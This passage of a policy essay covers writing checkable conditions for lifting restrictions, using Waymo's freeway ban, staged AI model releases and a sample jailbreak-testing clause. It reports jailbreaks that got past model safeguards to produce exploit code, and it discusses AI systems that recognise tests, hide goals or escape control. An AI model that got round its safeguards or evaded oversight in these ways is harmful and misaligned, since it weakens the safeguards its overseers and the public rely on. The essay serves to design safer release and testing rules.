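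Waymo began returning to freeways in stages on July 29, starting in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)). But Gizmodo relayed that San Francisco and Los Angeles would restart within days, too soon for Phoenix to yield much evidence. Federal regulators had cited 13 construction-zone cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, or about one every four days until the pause, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). By the rule for watching a repair, Waymo would have needed more than three weeks at the earlier volume of driving in both cities to show that it had halved the rate, and nearly four months to show a 90% reduction.

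The DMV imposed its freeway ban six days after the first of the two incidents it cited, and the order became public on November 17, as Potter reported. The DMV's published conditions for lifting the ban are the "effective corrective actions" and the evidence of safe detection already described.

Under the 2026 rules, Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV "shall lift" the restriction once it is satisfied. That wording sets no deadline for the DMV to decide whether it is satisfied. Waymo can also demand a hearing within 21 days if it asks within five days of receiving the order. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a member of its staff, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

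| Condition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| 50,000 test miles in each phase | The total, if the DMV releases the company's mileage records |
| No "unreasonable risk" | Only whether the DMV granted the permit |
| Cruise corrects its deficiencies | Only whether the DMV reinstated the permits |
| Waymo's cars safely detect construction zones and emergency vehicles | Whether the DMV accepted the evidence, but not how well the cars performed |
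| No driverless Waymo cars on California freeways for now | Compliance, by watching the freeways |
| No open federal recall of the driving software | The recall's status, on a public website |

The last row is one of the grounds on which the DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars, not a condition for Waymo's return. It makes a good trigger because another agency announces the event, but the word "may" means the DMV doesn't have to act.

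At least on paper, California's rules also require less testing after a failure than before a first approval, which is backwards. A company must drive 25,000 test miles to add freeways to its permit for the first time, but the provision on lifting a restriction sets no mileage for a company whose cars have already failed there. The DMV could still require more, and Waymo's tests with specialists at the wheel would be an obvious first stage.

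### Models that only some people may use

AI developers usually stage a release by choosing who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to eleven partners in a program called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

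Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. Before widely releasing models of similar ability, it wanted better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it would try these safeguards first on a less capable model. It did so later that month with Claude Opus 4.7. This order is sensible because a safeguard's failure does less harm on a weaker model. But Anthropic published no figure for how well the safeguards had to work, so outsiders could see that it had tried them but not whether they had passed. In November, the company still gave better classifiers as its condition for releasing new frontier models.

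Unauthorized users may also gain access during a limited release. Within weeks of the announcement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorized users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. A drafter should list unauthorized access among the events that suspend a stage, because evidence from 50 vetted organizations is a poor guide to what unvetted users would do.

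OpenAI made a comparable limited release the same month. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer security requests, to defenders it had vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Individuals could apply by verifying their identity, whereas Anthropic mainly selected organizations.

### Objections to staging

An early stage may be too small, or its conditions too easy, to reveal the harm. Waymo said in May that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", as SFist (2026) reported. At that rate, they would have passed about 610,000 zones in April and May, and 13 incursions would be one in 47,000. A stage with 600 zones would have had about a 1% chance of including an incursion. But the incursions happened on freeways, and the 10,000 presumably includes city streets. If only 1% of those zones were on freeways (an invented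 share), the freeway rate would be one in 470, and a stage with 600 freeway zones would have had about a 72% chance of including an incursion.

The drafter can therefore improve the odds of finding a fault by counting only encounters with the hazard and deliberately adding difficult ones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault partly to the car giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A tester who knew this would stage a closure and a second hazard together. The equivalent for AI models is to pay skilled attackers to test them during the early stages, since vetted customers have little reason to misuse their access. Neither method works for a catastrophe too rare to test for, so the case for the next step must then rest on other grounds.

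Commercial dependence is a harder problem, because each stage adds customers who will object if the restriction is reimposed. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, and its Los Angeles service has spread to places such as Long Beach, Anaheim and Irvine, where avoiding freeways could make some trips much longer (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around an AI model would have a stronger reason to object than a passenger whose trip takes longer.

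The best response is to set the triggers before the system has customers and to make the restriction easy to reimpose. The schedule can cap growth between stages, and customers can agree to keep an older model or a manual process ready until the last stage. Narrow restrictions also help. The DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless service in 2023 but only Waymo's freeway service in 2026, so most Waymo passengers could still get a ride. A legislature can still give in to angry customers, but with a written trigger it has to do so openly.

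Limited access can also favor large firms. Project Glasswing's partners could repair their own products with a model that smaller competitors couldn't use, and they gained early experience with it. Anthropic had a reasonable defense, because a flaw in an Apple or Microsoft operating system exposes far more people than a flaw in a start-up's app. That defense justifies access for repairing widely used software, but not for building new products. A drafter can limit what early users may do, publish the admission rule, reserve some places for small firms and universities, and set a date by which the decider must widen access or explain the delay.

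Minimum exposure requirements are also harder for small firms to meet, but the burden depends on how much exposure is required. Five cars driving 200 miles a day each would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. Five trucks driving 500 miles a day each would need 400 days to cover the million miles that California requires before driverless trucks can operate commercially.

### When the first step cannot be undone

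In the opening example, a trial with 2% of users risked about 2% of the harm. If the trial means publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall, the expected harm could be the full 5 rather than 0.1. Staging is equally unsuitable for a model that might copy itself off its developer's computers.

A step can also be irreversible in practice because the harm happens before anyone reacts. California took six days to bar Waymo from freeways and 22 days to suspend Cruise after the collision. Attackers with a model that finds software flaws could break into many systems in that time. Before approving a stage, the decider should estimate how long it would take to notice the danger and shut off access, and ask whether the harm that could occur in that time is acceptable. If it isn't, the system has to meet the full exit criterion before the first step.

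Developers can sometimes stage a release by model size instead. In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published the weights in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. It couldn't recall any of them, but each smaller model gave some evidence about the risks of the next. When it released the largest, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, it had set no criteria in advance for releasing the next size, and testing a small model can't reveal an ability that appears only in a larger one.

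A developer can also offer a model in stages on its own servers and decide separately whether to publish the weights. The hosted stages would show how ordinary users and outside attackers behave, but neither group could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to give a team of attackers access to them on secured computers and let the team try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

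## A worked example: rewriting a vague pause into a checkable one

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It promises, "We will not release the model generally until our systems for detecting misuse have improved." Most readers would guess roughly what the company means, but depending on how they interpret the promise, the company may have already met its condition for release or may never be able to meet it.

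| Words | Already met if | Never met if |
|---|---|---|
| "the model" | A lightly retrained copy counts as a different model, so the promise doesn't cover it | Every later version counts as the same model and needs another round of improvement |
| "release generally" | Selling access through a waiting list that admits everyone isn't "general" | (No such reading) |
| "systems for detecting misuse" | A new dashboard counts suspicious requests but blocks none | The word covers the systems of every firm that hosts the model |
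| "misuse" | The company now catches more spam | Nobody may use the model for any harm, down to a dishonest email |
| "have improved" | The filters catch one attack that they missed last month | The filters must stay ahead of every attack that people invent |

Anthropic's condition for widely releasing models like Claude Mythos Preview was just as loose. In April 2026 it wrote that it would "need to make progress" on safeguards, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and declared the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the change took less than three months.

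Anthropic did publish evidence. Participants in an outside bug bounty had attacked the safeguards for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. The April promise included no rule for deciding which result mattered more, so supporters and critics of the release could each cite the one that favored their side.

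### Naming the act, the hazard and the measure

The invented company can replace "release generally" with "let the public use Model X, free or paid, directly or through another company's product". It could still give the model to organizations it names publicly, so defenders can use it to repair their software.

The rewritten pause has to name one specific hazard instead of "misuse". Anthropic published a draft in July 2026 that sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of a security professional's job. The other two classes are low-risk dual uses and harmless uses such as debugging. The first two classes are a reasonable starting list of requests for defining the hazard. A company that also worries about biological weapons would need a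 second clause with its own list.

The hazard should cover only help that attackers can't already get elsewhere, so the drafter has to name the models that Model X will be compared with. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That would have been serious in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Comparing against whatever is available at the time makes sense for grading new jailbreaks, but in an exit criterion it would weaken the standard whenever a rival released a dangerous model, so the clause uses a fixed list.

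Requiring zero harmful answers would probably keep every current model restricted. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The clause therefore counts reusable jailbreak methods instead of single answers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anyone can check whether a method meets that threshold, but one that worked on 70% of requests would be nearly as useful to an attacker, so the clause sets the threshold at one-quarter.

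*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could run such a test. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid attackers try to get answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). The attackers should be at least as skilled and motivated as the people they stand in for. When the developer would have banned an attacker's account, the attacker carries on and the tester adds the delay that a ban would have caused. The clause below omits that adjustment, which makes the test slightly harder to pass than real conditions would justify.

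### Deciding what brings the restriction back

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's general release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

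Anthropic then tested weaker models and reported that many could find the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. It also trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic complained that the two sides had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was.

A drafter can avoid much of this by defining a serious break in advance and choosing a restriction that the company can apply within hours. Fable 5 already passes risky requests to an older, weaker model. The clause uses the same method, so a break would affect most users very little.

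Anthropic's July draft also proposes a severity scale from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Graders may raise the resulting level but not lower it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. If developers and governments agree on a scale, a drafter could use one of its levels as the trigger. The rule against lowering a level is better suited to starting a restriction than to ending one, because a cautious grader who can always raise the level can keep a restriction in force indefinitely.

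The company also shouldn't be the only place to report a break. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found that most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Under the clause, reports go to an outside laboratory, which could be a government laboratory for the most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised after the June dispute to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that the law should require such testing.

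### The finished clause

Every number in the clause is illustrative. The table shows where each one comes from.

| Number | Derivation |
|---|---|
| 10 of 40 requests | One-quarter of the set |
| Half as helpful | An attacker with half an answer may find the rest elsewhere |
| 1,850 hours | 3.7 × 500, to show that an expert needs more than 500 hours (three months of full-time work) to find a break |
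| 350 more hours per retry | 0.7 × 500, so that a system at the 500-hour limit has less than a 5% chance of ever passing |
| 15 attackers | 1,850 ÷ 15 is about 123 hours each, or three weeks of full-time work |
| 60 days to test | Five weeks if the attackers work 25 hours a week, with time left for grading |
| 15 working days to rule | Five to read the report, five for questions, five to write the ruling |
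| 1 million users | 2% of an expected 50 million |
| 45 days | 30 to connect suspicious requests spread over many accounts, 15 to investigate them |
| 3 days to confirm a break | One to rerun the requests, one to grade the answers, one spare |
| 24 hours to block it | Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its filters daily |
| 30 days' notice | The panel meets monthly, so at least one meeting falls within the notice |

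The clause reads:

1. *Restricted act.* The company will not let the public use Model X, free or paid, directly or through another company's product, until this clause allows it. It may give access to organizations that it names publicly.
2. *Hazard.* Someone gets help from Model X with a cyberattack that the three comparison models in Annex A could not have given.
3. *Measure.* The laboratory keeps a secret set of 40 requests for such help. A break is one method that gets useful answers to at least 10 of them from Model X, with the filters that the company plans to release. An answer is useful if two of three graders rate it at least half as helpful as the answer that Model X gives without filters.
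4. *Pass mark.* The attackers find no break.
5. *Number of trials.* At least 15 outside experts attack for 1,850 hours in total. Each later attempt takes 350 hours more than the one before. The company registers every attempt publicly before it starts, and abandoned attempts count.
6. *Tester.* The panel draws the laboratory by lot from a public list of at least three. The company pays a fixed fee, and attackers earn a bonus for each break. The laboratory publishes the result without details that would help an attacker.
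7. *Decider.* A panel of three rules only on whether the result meets paragraphs 3 to 5. The company appoints one member, the government's AI testing institute appoints another, and those two choose the third.
8. *Deadline.* The laboratory reports within 60 days of registration, or the panel draws another. The panel rules within 15 working days of the report.
9. *Default rule.* If the laboratory reports a pass and the panel misses its deadline, stage 1 begins. Otherwise the restriction stays.
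10. *Stages.* In stage 1, the company may admit up to 1 million users for 45 days. If the laboratory confirms a break, the 45 days start again once the company has blocked it. After 45 days without a confirmed break, the company may release Model X generally. It may update its filters at any time.
11. *Reimposition.* Anyone may report a break to the laboratory, which confirms or rejects it within 3 days. If the company has not blocked a confirmed break within 24 hours, it sends all cybersecurity requests to its own older model in Annex A until it has. If someone uses a break to interrupt a hospital, bank, utility or public service, the company does the same until Model X passes a new attempt.
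12. *Amendments.* The company publishes any change 30 days before it takes effect. A change that would let a failing result pass needs the panel's consent. Nobody changes paragraphs 2 to 5 between the registration of an attempt and the ruling.

This is far too long for a press release. The company could keep its original sentence in the announcement and link to the clause.

### Four questions for the draft

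*Could the company meet it while the danger remains?* It could. A method that unlocks nine of the 40 requests might still work, because it doesn't count as a break. A large enough crowd of attackers will also find a break that 15 experts missed, and paragraph 11 only limits how long that break stays open.

The last sentence of paragraph 10 leaves the most serious gap. The company needs to update its filters quickly to block new attacks, but the sentence also lets it pass the test with very strict filters and relax them afterward. The company could do this in good faith. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters stricter than it thought ideal, and said at launch that it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible. If the invented company did the same and then narrowed its filters, the 1,850 hours of testing would have been done on filters it no longer used.

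A safe system could still fail the test through bad luck. Suppose an expert would need 5,000 hours on average to break Model X, ten times the limit. The model would have about a 31% chance of failing its first attempt and about an 89% chance of passing by its second. Bad luck would therefore typically cause a few months' delay, during which the named organizations could still use the model. The company could reduce the risk of failing by running a longer test that allows one break.

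*Can either side stall it?* The panel can't block stage 1 by refusing to rule on a passing report. But a critic of the company could stall the process earlier by refusing to agree on the third panel member, because the panel draws the laboratory and doesn't exist until its first two members choose a third. The drafter should name a reserve member in advance. After release, opponents could also send the laboratory more false reports than it can answer. Under the draft, an unanswered report has no effect, which protects the company from this tactic but could delay the response to a real break.

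*Would opponents agree that the company had met it?* They would probably agree about the hours and the number of breaks. They might disagree about whether an answer was half as helpful as the unfiltered one, so the clause uses three graders and a vote. In the June dispute, if Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique gave users nothing that weaker models couldn't. It would therefore have unlocked few or none of the 40 requests, and both sides could have known this within three days. A government that thought the comparison models were themselves too dangerous would still object, but to Annex A rather than to the result.

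The following text replaces the last sentence of paragraph 10 to close the gap: "The company may add filters at any time. It may not remove, replace or loosen a tested filter until Model X passes a new attempt with the changed filters." An extra filter can only block more requests, so the company can respond to an attack within hours without undoing what the test established.

Extra filters also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's did in June, and a company that started with very strict filters would soon have a product few people wanted. Paragraph 4 therefore gets a second condition: "With the same filters, Model X answers at least 900 of 1,000 harmless security questions." The 900 is also illustrative. At that rate, someone who asks ten such questions a day is blocked about once a day. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that similarly scores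 models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure couldn't serve as this pass mark because it covers all sessions, many of which presumably had nothing to do with security.

The new condition could needlessly keep a safe but overcautious model off the market. A company willing to sell such a model could leave the condition out and rely on the rule about loosening.

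### Trying the same method on superintelligence

The 2025 statement quoted by Hardin would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The method used for Model X makes these conditions only partly checkable.

When an attacker breaks Model X, the tester can see the harmful answer on the screen, but no accepted test shows whether a superintelligent system is safe. Such a system might behave well in every trial only because it recognizes the tests. Testers also couldn't responsibly run thousands of trials to estimate a failure rate if one failure might be catastrophic. Finke considers none of that paper's conditions sufficient on its own, and expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on how to address AI risks would currently produce contradictory answers with no clear majority.

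A drafter can still write the following, again with illustrative numbers:

1. *Restricted act.* Nobody may train an AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
2. *Hazard.* A system that outperforms people escapes their control.
3. *Decider.* A council of the member governments may loosen the ban by a two-thirds vote.
4. *Review dates.* The council reviews the ban every two years, on the first Monday in March, and publishes its reasons.
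5. *Milestones.* The council may not vote to loosen the ban until:
   - researchers have found the hidden goal in each of 59 models in which an outside team planted one;
   - hired intrusion teams have failed for 12 months to copy a dummy file stored like a future system's weights;
   - every member government has published and rehearsed a plan for stopping a system that escapes control.
6. *Effect of the milestones.* Reaching them permits a vote. It does not show that superintelligence is safe.
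7. *Measure, pass mark and number of trials.* None yet.
8. *Default rule.* The ban stays until the council votes to loosen it.

The limit on training is the one Scher and colleagues propose. The test uses 59 models because a method that misses one hidden goal in 20 would have only a 5% chance of finding all 59. Requiring a two-thirds vote stops a bare majority from loosening the ban, and reviewing the ban every two years leaves time for new research. Twelve months gives the intrusion teams time to try slow methods, such as getting someone hired.

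The milestones are necessary but not sufficient. If researchers can't find goals that someone planted on purpose, they are unlikely to find ones that arise by accident in a more capable system. Finding the planted goals would be much weaker evidence that they can find accidental ones, because accidental goals may be harder to recognize and methods that work below the training limit may fail above it. Although anyone can check whether researchers have reached a milestone, nobody yet knows how much danger would remain after they had reached all of them.

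The training limit is only a proxy for dangerous ability. Finke suggests that a restriction on a specific ability, such as autonomous self-replication, might need no relaxation condition because it would target the danger directly. But Finke adds that nobody has defined such abilities in a way that developers couldn't get around.

### Three honest ways to draft the ban

With paragraph 7 empty, the drafter has three honest options.

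| | Ban without an exit | Ban with a body that must write the criteria | Ban that governments must renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its supporters admit | They don't know what evidence would be enough | Nobody can write the test yet | Nobody knows how long the danger will last |
| If nobody acts | The ban stays | The ban stays | The ban ends |
| Who gains from delay | Supporters | Supporters | Opponents |

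A ban with no exit is better than one with an exit nobody can interpret, because supporters don't have to pretend that a test exists. But a ban with no exit gives researchers no target, and opponents can fairly call it permanent.

A body with a duty to write the criteria would eventually give researchers a target. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would create something similar for AI in general. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover loss of control. For superintelligence, six months might only be enough to produce descriptions too vague to check. The drafter should let the body answer "no adequate test exists yet", provided that it explains what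 is missing and sets a date for its next answer.

A ban that governments must renew forces them to reconsider it, but it also ends if they are distracted or quarreling. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ran for ten years with one possible extension of up to five. Finke recounts that the two countries extended it a month before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired without anyone having to show that nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

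Anyone who thinks that lifting the ban on superintelligence too early could do irreversible harm will probably prefer the second option. It keeps the ban in place by default, and its review dates require the body to keep looking for a test. Renewal suits restrictions that a government can quickly reimpose, such as a limit on a hosted model. Someone who thinks the danger is small will prefer renewal for superintelligence too, and drafting cannot settle that disagreement.

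### A checklist for somebody else's clause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. A reader can look for those gaps and several others in a few minutes:

- Underline every word like "improved", "adequate" or "robust". Which of them have a test attached?
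- Invent one result that should narrowly pass and another that should narrowly fail. Would a supporter and an opponent of the restriction sort them the same way?
- Would the system pass today? If so, what is the restriction waiting for?
- Can the restricted company do everything that the clause requires, or does it depend on somebody else?
- Who runs the test, who pays for it and who rules on the result? Can the company replace any of them?
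- How many times may the company try, and will outsiders hear about the failures?
- What happens on the day after a missed deadline, and who benefits?
- Does the test cover the version and safeguards that people will actually use?
- What would bring the restriction back, and could the company apply it within hours?
- Who can change the wording, and can they do it while a test is under way?
- If nobody knows how to write the exit, does the clause admit it?
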